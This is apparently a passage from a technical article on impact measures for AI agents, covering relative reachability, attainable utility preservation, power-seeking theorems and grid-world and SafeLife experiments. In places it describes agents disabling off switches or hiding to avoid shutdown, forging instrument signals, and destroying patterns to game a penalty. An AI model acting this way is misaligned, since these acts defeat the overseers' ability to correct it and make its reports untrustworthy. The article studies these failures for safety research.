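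This measure, unlike a limit on total entropy, applies to one boundary at a time, so the heat from moving furniture elsewhere does not obscure the result. If someone drew a boundary around the library, its staff and its catalogue, a random order imposed from outside could count for up to 18 million bits.

A boundary can be crossed without being violated. In the post's example, two single-celled organisms open their boundaries to exchange DNA, each following its own decision-making process. Surgery with the patient's consent is presumably not a violation either. The post speculates that people with different values could agree on boundaries more easily than on most other preferences, because information and causation mean the same thing to everyone. It cites the Belmont Report, a statement of ethical principles for US research on human subjects, as an example of a large institution adopting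 respect for people's autonomy.

The number of bits is still a poor measure of the amount of harm. A machine that always fires its pulse produces no infiltration, because nothing about it is uncertain. One critic of the definition noticed that the result depends on which possible histories the calculation includes. It detects a bullet's threat to a boundary only if it includes both histories where the bullet is fired and histories where it isn't. The full definition also tests whether the system goes on making decisions as before, which helps because a dead person fails that test whatever the infiltration was. Another critic doubted that the mathematics could follow a grasshopper, whose boundary moves to a different region of space when it hops.

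### When the agent's concepts change

All of these designs work only if the agent's features keep the same meaning. Suppose the agent incurs a penalty for turning a floor into a heap of tiles, because that change is not on its whitelist. If it later learns to see the floor as 400 separate tiles, it can pull one up without penalty because the tile is still a tile, even though nobody has edited the list.

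Whitelisting's inventor at first hoped for a simple rule, that an agent should give the same world the same score before and after its concepts change. A designer can at least test this by recording a set of scenes, including one with a torn-up floor, and checking that the updated agent still assigns them the same penalties. This would catch a changed penalty for the floor, but would miss mistakes that appear only in unrecorded scenes.

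Armstrong and Levinstein can avoid part of the problem because their variables don't need a precise meaning. They would define the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange as whatever signal arrives along a particular wire, a definition that doesn't change when the AI learns a new theory of finance. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire would carry silence or noise, which still distinguishes that world from the others.

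However, an AI that controls the wire can close the exchange and still send the expected numbers down it. *The mathematics of reduced impact* notes this danger and suggests giving the AI concepts good enough that the variables refer to the world rather than to the instruments. That makes forgery harder, but it makes the penalty depend on the AI's concepts again, and those can change as it learns.

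## Can an agent be told to preserve what can still be done?

If a robot locks a library's front door, readers mind because they can no longer get to the books, even though none of the books has moved. This suggests that an agent could measure its side effects by what its actions have made harder to do, rather than by how much they have changed the world.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give a practical reason for the change. People will probably want the agent to do something else in the same place later. If the agent breaks a vase while carrying a box, it can't put flowers in that vase tomorrow. The designer doesn't have to think of vases, as long as the possible later tasks include some that involve a vase.

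### Why not simply forbid irreversible actions?

*Reachability* is a number for how easily an agent can get from one state to another. Krakovna and colleagues, in their earlier paper on relative reachability, define it as

R(x; y) = average of γᴺ

Here x is the agent's current state, y is the target state, and N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y under the best policy for reaching y. The formula takes an average because N can depend on chance. With the discount factor γ at 0.9, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9, a state ten steps away has 0.35, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. If γ is 1, delay doesn't matter, and reachability is the probability that the agent ever reaches y.

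The obvious penalty is *unreachability*, which is 1 − R(state now; baseline). Research on how to stop agents from doing lasting damage while they learn, known as safe exploration, has often used a similar rule to keep the starting state reachable.

Suppose γ is 1 and a robot cook has to make an omelette. It breaks an egg, which nobody can put back together, so the reachability of the starting state falls to 0 and the penalty rises to its maximum of 1. If the cook then sets the kitchen on fire, the penalty is still 1. The rule therefore does not discourage further damage after the first irreversible step, and many ordinary tasks begin with such a step.

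The step may even be harmless. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, a robot in a cramped room has to push a box out of its way. If it pushes the box to the right, it can push it back later, but it will end up on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting state. If it pushes the box into a corner, the box stays there for good. Both moves score 1, so the robot takes whichever is quicker.

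Some checks on today's agents have the same weakness. *POLAR* (2026), a system for preventing harmful tool calls by language-model agents, includes for comparison a critic that must label each proposed call "reversible" or "irreversible", so it can't distinguish a small loss from a ruinous one. POLAR itself grades calls between 0 and 1, gives partial credit where a later action can make up some of the loss, and adds up the losses over a sequence of calls.

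### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues' repair is to look at every state the agent might want to reach, and not only at the baseline:

d(now; baseline) = (1/|S|) × Σₛ max(R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0)

S is the set of all states, and |S| is the number of states. For each state s, the formula takes the reachability s would have had from the baseline and subtracts its current reachability. The max replaces negative results with 0, so only losses count, and the formula then averages these losses over all states. Under this formula, the box in the corner scores worse than the box on the right, because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else.

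Gains count as 0, so they can't cancel losses as they can under a limit on net entropy production, and the agent can't make up for destroying one option by creating another. Empowerment, which measures how much the agent's choices affect what happens next, lacks that protection because it may stay the same when the agent loses one reachable state and gains a different one.

How well the measure tracks the amount of damage depends on what counts as a state. Suppose γ is 1 and there are ten vases, each whole or broken, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. At first the robot can reach every state, since it could break any combination of vases. Once it has broken one, the 512 states in which that vase is whole can no longer be reached, and the measure is 0.5. Breaking a second vase raises it to 0.75, and breaking all ten raises it to 0.999. This is better than a penalty that reaches its maximum after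 one vase, but the tenth vase adds only about 0.001.

The designer can make the penalty more even by grouping the states. With 20 groups ("vase 1 is whole", "vase 1 is broken" and so on), each broken vase makes one group unreachable and adds 0.05 to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps using human feedback. They also suggest using a representative sample of states, because comparing every pair is impractical outside tiny worlds.

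### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from the problem that a designer may give an agent the wrong reward function. If the designer of a factory robot corrects the function only after the robot has wrecked the equipment that the right task needs, the correction comes too late. The robot can't know the right task in advance, but spilled paint makes every task that needs a clean floor harder, and a smashed machine rules out every product it could have made. An agent that stays able to pursue many goals will therefore often stay able to pursue the right one.

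The method, *attainable utility preservation* or AUP, uses a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent never actually pursues. For each auxiliary goal i it estimates a *Q-value*, Qᵢ(s, a). This is the total discounted reward the agent could expect under goal i if it took action a in state s and from then on did its best for that goal. The formulas are

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

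reward received = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

R(s, a) is the ordinary task reward, ∅ is the null action, and Σ adds up the results for all the auxiliary goals. The vertical bars drop any minus sign, so gains and losses both count. The weight λ (lambda) has the same role as β in the other formulas.

Suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals, with Q-values of 4 and 6 if it does nothing. An action would change them to 1 and 9. The first value falls by 3 and the second rises by 3, so the penalty is 6, not 0. The scale is 10, so with λ at 0.5 the agent loses 0.5 × 6/10 = 0.3 points.

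Dividing by the scale removes the arbitrary units of the auxiliary goals, since multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by a thousand would increase the penalty and the scale by the same factor. The division also gives λ a rough meaning. In Turner and colleagues' test worlds, reaching the target earns 1 point and ends the episode, after which the agent can achieve nothing under any auxiliary goal. The penalty then equals the scale, so the agent receives 1 − λ for finishing and would never finish if λ were above 1.

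AUP and relative reachability are closely related. Krakovna and colleagues write both as a weighted sum

Σᵢ wᵢ × f(Vᵢ(baseline) − Vᵢ(now))

where Vᵢ is how well the agent could do at goal i from a given state, wᵢ is the goal's weight, and f says how to treat the difference. Relative reachability has one goal for each state, worth 1 if the agent gets there, and an f that ignores gains. AUP allows any goals and uses the absolute value. A designer could also mix the two, for instance by applying the absolute value to reachability.

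### Why charge an agent for becoming more capable?

Turner and colleagues penalize gains in a robot's abilities as well as losses, because people have to be able to correct the robot. They do this even though nobody minds a robot getting better at the task people want it to do. Suppose a factory robot is painting vases the wrong colour, and somebody is coming to switch it off. If it does nothing, it will soon be unable to achieve any goal. If it hides behind the machinery, it keeps all its abilities, so every Q-value is higher than if it had done nothing. Hiding therefore incurs a large penalty if the penalty is based on the absolute value of each change, but none if it counts only losses.

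This works only if the comparison extends past the moment of shutdown. Suppose a single auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the robot stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. If the robot disables its off switch now, it can expect 250 points. If it does nothing now but could still disable the switch on the next step, it can expect 249. The difference is only 1, even though disabling the switch determines whether the robot stays on. If the robot instead compares disabling the switch with doing nothing until after it has been switched off, almost all of the 250 points count as a gain.

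Penalizing gains also discourages the agent from collecting money, computers or influence, which would help with nearly any goal. Naiff and Goel consider this an added benefit of the method. But the same penalty can hinder improvements that people want, as Krakovna and colleagues point out. A robot that clears rubble from a corridor makes many goals easier to reach, including goals nobody has given it, and is penalized for all of them.

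### Preparing for the next task

The 2020 paper reaches a similar measure by way of a reward. Besides its task reward, the agent receives

β × D(s) × Σᵢ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

Each i is a possible future task, to reach one particular state. F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and Krakovna and colleagues make every state equally likely to be the goal. Vᵢ(s) is again the average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent would need to complete task i from its present state s. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ if it has not, because the discount factor γ is used here as the chance that the task continues. They set β to the highest value at which the agent still finishes its current task.

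A rule against irreversible actions is the special case with only one possible future task, which is returning to the start. The problem with this rule is that once an agent can no longer return, it has no other tasks to protect.

In this simple form, the reward gives the agent a reason to interfere. Once a diner eats the sushi, every future task that involves the sushi becomes impossible, so the agent earns more reward by taking the plate away. The paper therefore adds an imaginary second agent, which has followed the baseline policy from the beginning. Both agents attempt the future task, and the reward comes only when both have completed it. In a deterministic environment, V becomes γ raised to the number of steps the slower agent needs.

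If the second agent would need 2 steps for some task and the real agent, because of what it has done, needs 5, then with γ at 0.9 the real agent receives 0.9⁵ = 0.59 instead of the 0.9² = 0.81 it could have had. If the real agent needed only 1 step, it would still receive 0.81, because it has to wait for the second agent. If the second agent could never do the task, because the diner has eaten the sushi, the reward is 0 whatever the real agent does, so the real agent has no reason to take the plate.

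The shortfall of 0.22 in the first case equals the loss that relative reachability would count for that state with the same baseline. The two methods produce the same incentives in worlds without chance. The proof that the agent has no reason to interfere is also limited to those worlds.

### A hundred dusty books

The example of a small library shows how differently these measures and an entropy limit treat the same act. A robot earns 1 point for dusting 100 books, each weighing a kilogram, and putting them back on the shelf. Until they are reshelved, the books stand on a trolley in catalogue order. Reshelving them without keeping that order is quicker and earns the robot another 0.1 points.

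Either way, the robot lifts 100 kilograms by about a metre, which takes 980 joules and creates about 3.3 joules per kelvin of entropy once the energy has become heat. The random order adds 525 bits of disorder, or 5 × 10⁻²¹ joules per kelvin. To make that difference outweigh 0.1 points, a designer would have to set the penalty at 2 × 10¹⁹ points per joule per kelvin, and the robot would then lose more than 6 × 10¹⁹ points for the lifting alone. The careless method probably uses less electricity because it is quicker, so an entropy penalty would slightly favour it.

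For relative reachability, group the states by which title is lying on a reader's desk, and ignore where the other 99 books are. When the books are in order, the robot can fetch any title in one step, so with γ at 0.9 each group has a reachability of 0.9. If the robot shuffles them and keeps no record, it has to look at one book after another, one step each, and the right title is equally likely to turn up at any step from the 1st to the 100th:

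(0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰⁰) / 100 ≈ 0.09

Each title loses 0.81, so the average loss is also 0.81. With β at 1, the robot loses 0.81 points for the shuffle and gains 0.1, so it puts the books back in order. The future-tasks reward falls in the same proportion, from 0.9 to 0.09 for each request.

For AUP, suppose there are five auxiliary goals, each worth 1 point when a particular title reaches the desk. The penalty is 5 × 0.81 = 4.05 and the scale is 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, so the scaled penalty is 4.05 / 4.5 = 0.9. (Q-values also include the step taken by the action itself, but this shrinks both numbers equally and leaves their ratio unchanged.) With λ at 0.67, Turner and colleagues' usual setting, AUP deducts 0.67 × 0.9 ≈ 0.6 points for the shuffle, so the robot again keeps the books in order.

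Both results depend on the discount. With γ at 1, the loss is zero because the robot can still find every book eventually. That seems a little lenient but not absurd, since someone can sort a library again. Shuffling a store of unlabelled tissue samples still causes a loss with γ at 1, because the chance of getting a given patient's result onto the right chart falls from 1 to 0.01, and no amount of time restores it.

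The example also assumes that the robot no longer knows where the books are. If it remembered the new order, it could still fetch any title in one step and both measures would be zero, but a reader looking along the shelf would have just as much trouble finding a book. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which proposes a way to train AI systems to care for people, makes the general point that AUP and the future-tasks method protect the agent's own options.

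### The same shuffle with different goals

Now the designer changes only what the measure counts. The robot shuffles the books whenever the cost is below the 0.1 points it gains.

| What the measure counts | Cost of the shuffle (points) | Does the robot shuffle? |
|---|---|---|
| AUP: five particular titles | 0.60 | no |
| AUP: a random score for every title | 0.20 | no |
| AUP: one particular title and nine goals about the building | 0.06 | yes |
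| AUP: only goals about the building | 0 | yes |
| Relative reachability: which title is on the desk | 0.81 | no |
| Relative reachability: the exact order of the shelf | less than 0.0001 | yes |

The goals about the building might be to keep the room at 20 °C, turn on the lights, have 100 books on the shelf and get back to the charger. The robot can do all of these just as well when the books are in the wrong order, so AUP doesn't penalize the shuffle. If one of ten goals is about a title, AUP adds a penalty, but it is small because it is averaged over all ten. The designer would have to raise λ above 1.1 to stop the shuffle, and with λ above 1, an agent whose task ends the episode would not finish the task.

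In the second row, each auxiliary goal gives every title a random score between 0 and 1. With the books in order, the robot fetches the highest-scoring book, which on average scores 0.99 and is worth 0.89 after the one-step discount. After a shuffle, the best policy is to take the first book that scores at least 0.63 instead of searching for the highest-scoring one, and the discounted value of this policy is also about 0.63. A random goal is fairly easy to satisfy with some other book, but a reader usually wants a specific one.

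The last row may be the most surprising, because relative reachability needs no auxiliary goals yet still depends on the designer's choices. It registers the shuffle only if somebody has first grouped the states by something readers want. Suppose instead that each state is one exact order of the 100 books and the robot can swap two books per step. Almost every order is more than 90 swaps away from the catalogue order, and the same is true of the shuffled order. Nearly all orders therefore have a reachability close to zero both before and after the shuffle, so the average loss is tiny.

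### Would random goals be about air molecules?

Turner and colleagues chose their auxiliary goals at random, and as few as five were enough in their small worlds. Those worlds contain little besides the agent and the objects in the test, so a random goal is bound to involve something relevant.

In a forum discussion of impact measures, Krakovna doubted that this would carry over to the real world. Most of what varies in a real room, such as heat, draughts and the positions of air molecules, doesn't matter to anyone, and she expected random goals to be mostly about such things. The arithmetic supports her expectation. An ordinary room contains about 10²⁷ air molecules, so if a goal gave each molecule and each book the same weight, the hundred books would account for about one part in 10²⁵ of its score. An agent that can't steer single molecules would find such a goal about equally attainable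 whatever it did to the library, and if it had a fan, it would be penalised mostly for making draughts.

She considered giving the agent coarser senses, so that all arrangements of the air look alike to it. But the agent could not then tell ordinary air from air containing a poisonous gas. She also doubts that anyone could filter out irrelevant detail automatically, which is partly why she doubts that a useful measure can be free of human values.

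Alexander Turner, who had earlier invented whitelisting, replied that she was criticizing a different kind of measure. Turner had come to think that researchers go wrong as soon as they treat impact as a change in the state of the world. Suppose one choice would rotate a shell of distant stars that nobody could ever reach by 180 degrees, and another would ruin the Earth except for what one person needs to survive. The first prevents the person from reaching any state they could otherwise have reached, so relative reachability gives it the maximum score. People would still say the second matters far more, because it affects what they can get. Turner argued that people find an event important when it changes how well they can achieve their goals, and that changes in objects matter only when they have this effect.

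This is a persuasive account of how people judge importance. Losing one's keys or being locked in a room hardly changes any object, and both are a great nuisance. But another participant in the discussion separated the theory from the method. The theory is about people's actual goals. AUP has to work without knowing those goals, so it substitutes auxiliary goals and the agent's own abilities. The example of the stars supports the theory and says nothing about whether random substitutes will do. (The same participant also thought that a version of reachability that penalized gains would behave much like AUP.)

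### What if the goals are about what the agent observes?

Turner's more specific reply was that AUP in the real world would use goals that score sequences of the agent's own actions and observations, rather than states of the world. One such goal might be to see as many blue pixels as possible through a camera. A camera doesn't show individual molecules, so the goals don't depend on them. In another of Turner's examples, someone irreversibly paints part of a wall yellow. Relative reachability would count this as a large side effect, but an agent that prefers other colours can look at another part of the room, so its attainable utility hardly changes.

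This answers the objection about molecules, at least for goals that depend simply on pixels, but it doesn't resolve the library example. A robot that wants to see blue can find a blue book or a blue sky just as easily after the shuffle. The yellow wall was harmless because the agent could get the same pixels elsewhere, and the same reasoning makes the shuffled books look harmless. So the reply removes a source of false alarms but doesn't show that AUP would detect what readers have lost.

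### Do most goals depend on power?

Turner's second argument doesn't require any auxiliary goal to be about something people value. Whatever an agent wants, it will usually do better if it is still running, has money and can go where it likes. A large gain or loss of power should therefore change how well the agent can achieve even randomly chosen goals.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, later gave this idea a mathematical form. They define an agent's power in a state as

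power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over goals of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the best total discounted reward the agent can expect from state s under a given goal. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent cannot control it. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

One of their results concerns an agent choosing between two paths. If the options on the right include a copy of all the options on the left, plus others, then going right is the better choice for most reward functions. A copy here means the same pattern of choices leading to different states. Shutdown is often like the left path, because a switched-off agent has one possible future while a running one has many. The proof applies to agents that pursue their goal perfectly, and the researchers leave extending it to trained systems for later work.

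This is a good reason to use random goals to detect an agent that avoids shutdown or takes over a power grid. But the same mathematics shows that random goals can be insensitive to smaller losses. Suppose a goal gives each possible final outcome a random score between 0 and 1. With one outcome available, the agent expects to score 1/2. With two, it can pick the better one and expects 2/3, and with n it expects n/(n + 1). Going from two outcomes to one therefore lowers its expected score by 1/6. Going from 1,000 outcomes to 500 also removes half its options, but lowers its expected score only from 0.999 to 0.998.

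Another result matters even more for damage that entropy misses. If an agent can go back and forth between two states in a single step, its power in the two states differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.996, the difference is at most 0.004. A robot that has swapped the labels on two bags of blood can swap them back in one step, so its power has hardly changed, even if a nurse is about to collect one of the bags.

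Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision theory and does not assume that goals take the form of discounted rewards. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but proves that the claim often cannot rank an agent's options without some knowledge of the agent's goals. The library and the blood bags fit this result, because neither arrangement gives the robot more power in general, and the arrangements differ only for somebody who wants a particular book or type of blood. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

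*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it, and argues that the second is much harder to establish. This objection to arguments about power has less force against AUP, which relies only on the first claim because it measures what the agent could achieve and does not predict what it will try to do.

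*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also supports choosing auxiliary goals loosely when the aim is to keep an agent under control. (A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or switch it off.) The paper uses auxiliary goals in a term that rewards reversibility, alongside separate terms for obeying commands and keeping the off switch usable. Its proof requires only that the auxiliary goals be sufficiently diverse. But proving that an agent will keep its off switch working doesn't establish what it will do to its surroundings in the meantime.

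### How much does the designer have to know?

By 2021 Turner was giving more specific advice than to pick auxiliary goals at random. When Filan asked on AXRP whether the goals should be about the temperature and pressure of the air or the position of each molecule, Turner wanted neither and recommended goals in the same format as the agent's task. If the task reward depends on objects, the auxiliary goals should too.

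This is sensible, and because a person wrote the task, it brings in some knowledge of what people care about, but perhaps not enough. The dusting robot's reward might depend only on how clean each shelf is, and goals in that format would not reflect the shuffle at all. Turner thought the main danger from very capable agents was that they would take power, not that they would break vases, and was "leaning against" there being a clean way to prevent them from taking power by adjusting what an agent maximizes.

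Krakovna thought a measure that draws on human values only has to be easier to design than a full account of what people want, and that a set of goals covering a broad sample of things people care about would probably meet that standard. After a long exchange with Turner and others, she also worked out that both measures give stable answers if the designer groups together all the states that are equivalent under people's goals and separates the ones that aren't. If nobody cares whether a vase is blue or green, both colours belong in one group, and an agent that later learns to tell them apart should score a broken vase just as before.

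That requires less of a designer than listing everything people value and how much they value it. The designer of the dusting robot would have to know that readers ask for books by title, but not which titles they prefer or how much losing one would upset them.

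## What happened when these measures were tested?

Most tests of relative reachability and AUP take place in grid worlds, simple computer games in which an agent moves one square at a time and learns by trial and error. The agent receives a score for its task, and the experimenters keep a second, hidden score that falls if the agent causes the side effect they are testing for.

### Sushi, a vase and a box

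Krakovna and colleagues combined each of the three baselines with three deviation measures: unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. In the sushi, vase and box worlds, the agent gets 50 points for completing its task. The sushi task is to reach a goal square, and the agent can take a diner's plate off the belt on the way without losing time. The vase task is to lift a vase off a conveyor belt. The box task is to reach a goal, losing 1 point for each move, and the shortest route pushes a box into a corner where the agent can't get it out again. Each agent played 10,000 games, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 runs.

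| Penalty | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | usually leaves it | keeps it safe | wedges it in the corner |
| Unreachability, starting-state baseline | leaves it | keeps it safe | wedges it in the corner |
| Relative reachability or attainable utility, starting-state baseline | takes it | keeps it safe | pushes it aside |
| Unreachability with discounting, inaction baseline | leaves it | puts it back to break | wedges it in the corner |
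| Relative reachability or attainable utility, inaction baseline | leaves it | usually puts it back to break | pushes it aside |
| Relative reachability without discounting, losses only, inaction baseline | leaves it | keeps it safe | pushes it aside |
| Unreachability, stepwise baseline | leaves it | keeps it safe | wedges it in the corner |
| Relative reachability or attainable utility, stepwise baseline | leaves it | keeps it safe | pushes it aside |

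The starting-state baseline led to interference and the inaction baseline led to offsetting, as expected from the arguments about baselines. Unreachability passed the sushi test with the starting-state baseline only because the starting state becomes unreachable whatever the agent does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and doesn't affect the agent's choices.

In the first row of the table, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, on a scale from 0 (the behaviour the researchers feared) to 1 (the behaviour they wanted). Because an ordinary agent already avoids most of the harm in these two worlds, they test whether adding a penalty causes harm, and only the box world tests whether a penalty prevents it.

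Removing the discount solved the vase problem because the agent can put a vase back on the belt after lifting it off, so the lift carries no penalty and the agent has nothing to offset. This worked only when the measure ignored gains.

Ignoring gains had a disadvantage in a fourth world, where the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the game before the agent reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, an agent penalized using either relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, but not when it also counted gains.

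The researchers helped the agents by giving them a perfect simulator for predicting what would follow the null action. They also tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and kept the one with the best hidden score. Choosing β this way is a fair test of whether any weight works, but a designer without a hidden score can't do it.

### Five worlds for AUP

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) used five worlds in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. In each, the agent should avoid one side effect: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person who walks back and forth and disappears on contact, disabling its own off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to somebody. The agent earns 1 point for completing its task, and a hidden score deducts 2 for the side effect. An agent that finishes without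 the side effect scores 1, an idle agent 0, and one that finishes but causes the side effect −1.

The full version of AUP uses the stepwise baseline, counts gains as well as losses, and plans nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. It got the best possible result in all five tests. An ordinary learning agent failed the tests with the crate, the person and the off switch, and relative reachability failed those with the off switch and the vase.

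That comparison somewhat favors AUP, because relative reachability used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. AUP also failed the vase test with the inaction baseline, and the off-switch test when it counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it uses the stepwise baseline and counts gains as well as losses. The results are therefore good evidence for those two changes, but they don't show that it is better to measure AUP's goals than reachable states.

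A simpler version of AUP, with no model of the world, looked only one step ahead and disabled the off switch. It left the switch alone only when the penalty weight λ was above 1, but then the penalty kept it from reaching any goal square. When λ was too small, it pushed the crate into the corner.

The researchers suggest that a designer can lower λ until the agent becomes useful. But in a 2021 interview on AXRP, Alexander Turner expected competition to push companies with such a setting to allow more and more impact, until one of them allowed too much.

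Five random auxiliary goals were enough, instead of the usual 30. This is surprising because, if an agent's prospects under different goals were unrelated, finding one that happened to penalize the side effect should have taken an enormous number of random goals. Turner said on AXRP that this had no formal explanation in 2019, and that the later theorems about power were an attempt to find one.

### A larger world where damage spreads

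Each of these grid worlds has a few dozen states and one possible side effect. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a much larger test built on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and a live cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. These rules produce patterns that stay still, flicker or travel.

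In SafeLife, an agent walks around the grid adding and removing live cells. It earns 3 points for each cell it creates on a blue square and 1 for each red cell it removes. Green patterns, which don't affect its score, lie in between. If the agent removes one green cell, the rest of the pattern may collapse over the following steps. Some levels also contain "spawners", which keep producing yellow cells at random.

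To measure damage once the agent has finished, the researchers compare where the green cells are with where they would have been if it had never acted. A cell that has moved one square counts as about 0.2, one that has moved five squares as 0.76, and one that has vanished as 1. The researchers average each cell's state over 1,000 further steps, so a flickering pattern doesn't count as damaged just because it was sampled at a different moment. They then divide the result by the most damage the agent could have done.

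The agents learned using PPO, a common learning algorithm, and some received a simple penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state. The table gives averages over 100 levels.

| Task | Penalty per changed cell | Task score, as a share of the maximum | Damage to green | Disturbance of yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating cells | 0 | 48% | 0.35 | none present |
| Creating cells | 1 | 42% | 0.21 | none present |
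| Creating cells | 2 | 27% | 0.13 | none present |
| Removing cells, with spawners | 0 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Removing cells, with spawners | 0.5 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Removing cells, with spawners | 1 | 29% | 0.10 | 0.87 |

On still levels the penalty reduced the damage, but the agent also did less of its task. On levels with spawners the penalty caused much more damage. The unpenalized agent had hardly disturbed the yellow cells, since they differ by about 0.1 even between two runs that nobody interferes with. With a penalty of 0.5, the agent destroyed the yellow patterns to keep the board close to its starting state, which is the same kind of interference as taking the diner's sushi. An average game then lasted 988 steps instead of 131.

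In another set of levels, the agent only had to walk to an exit. A penalty of just 0.1 cut its success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing damage.

### One learned goal

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to SafeLife. A level has billions of possible states, so an agent could never learn to pursue a goal that gives each state its own random score. They needed a goal that was simple enough to learn but gave the agent no information about green cells.

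The agent first moves at random for 100,000 steps and records what it sees. A neural network learns to compress each picture of the board into a single number and to roughly redraw the picture from that number. The number becomes the only auxiliary reward, although nobody has chosen what it stands for.

The agent then spends a million steps learning to make the number high, which gives it the Q-values that AUP needs. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, it learns its real task with the AUP penalty added. The penalty's weight, λ, rises slowly from 0.001 to 0.1 over these steps, because an agent that faces a heavy penalty too early learns to do nothing.

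The table compares this agent with an ordinary PPO agent on four tasks.

| Task | Damage, compared with PPO | Reward, compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Creating cells, few green patterns | 28% | higher |
| Creating cells, more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Creating cells, with spawners | 39% | 111% |
| Removing red cells | about 75% | about the same |

These results are impressive for a goal that nobody designed. Wainwright and Eckersley had found a trade-off between safety and performance, but AUP improved both on two of the four tasks.

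The agent with the simple penalty on changed cells still did less damage than the AUP agent on the second and fourth tasks. Only the agent changes anything on those levels, so that penalty is close to the damage measure. The agent with the simple penalty earned less reward, however, and on levels with spawners it wandered and usually earned nothing.

There are several reasons for caution about the 28%. The researchers tuned their settings on that task before using them on the others. In later runs of the same task on newly generated levels, agents with the same settings did just over half as much damage as PPO, so the result depends a good deal on which levels are generated. The main comparison also tested each agent on the eight levels it had trained on. Damage tended to rise with more training levels but stayed below PPO's.

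The agent did well with one auxiliary goal but poorly with four or eight, and the researchers could not explain why. In the small worlds, adding goals had improved results. Raising λ to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

### Tests since 2025

Few recent experiments apply these measures to larger learned agents, and most of them borrow only part of the method.

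*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) bases its test on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. In the paper's simplest grid world, vats stand between the agent and its goal. An ordinary learning agent left only 3.8% of the vats intact, compared with 99.5% for an agent with a penalty that, like AUP's, uses values learned from random rewards.

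The researchers then put a person in a vat. The ordinary agent freed the person in 98.7% of games because the vat was in its way. With the penalty, the rescue rate fell to 0.3%, because the agent protected the vat just as carefully when someone was trapped inside. A separate reward for improving the person's situation raised the rate to 99.8%.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* compares AUP's fixed weight with its own adjustable weight, which rises after a harmful step and falls after a harmless one. In its grid world, eight species are common in summer and scarce in winter, and the agent does harm when it steps on an occupied square. Over long runs, the agents using each weight did harm on between 22% and 23% of steps, and the agent with the adjustable weight earned more reward, 70 versus 62.

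The results were less favorable to the adjustable agent in shorter trials of 70 steps. The fixed-weight agent's harm count was 88 in summer and 19 in winter, while the adjustable agent's was 61 and 55. The paper defends the extra winter harm as a sensible trade for exploring more of the grid. That may be right, but the adjustable agent's total was higher, at 116 compared with 107. The auxiliary goals named each of the eight species, so the trials tested how to set the weight, not whether uninformative goals can detect harm.

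The same paper applies AUP's formula to language models playing text adventures. One Claude model rates how useful each option is in the game, and five weaker ones rate it on matters such as honesty and fairness. The penalty is the sum of the differences between an option's ratings and those of the least harmful option. With a target of 10%, violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9% in one game, and the reward fell from 54 to 49. In another game, violations fell from 30% to 8.2%, and the reward fell by about a quarter.

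This result is useful, but it provides little evidence about whether preserving options protects anyone, because the paper replaces attainable utilities with moral ratings. It also says its method controls a long-run rate of violations and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) used the box world again, this time to test Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models knew the layout and the rules for moving, but their instructions didn't mention safety. Without warnings, both typically got a hidden score between 35 and 38, compared with 43 for the safe route. In one set of runs, the models could revise their own instructions after seeing only the task reward, and one model wrote, "Never move away from the goal's direction."

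A one-bit warning after each dangerous move raised both models' median score to 43 within three rounds. When a tenth of the harmless moves also triggered warnings, Claude's score fell back to 35. Gallego did not test AUP or reachability, but the experiment shows that a modern model doesn't necessarily avoid the corner unprompted.

Other recent work is more distantly related. *Learning to Undo* (2025) combines a learned estimate of the chance of returning to safety with a way to reverse a step. *Small agents should know what their tools do* cites relative reachability as a forerunner, but its examples of forbidden actions did no better than good examples alone.

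### Would an energy limit have done better?

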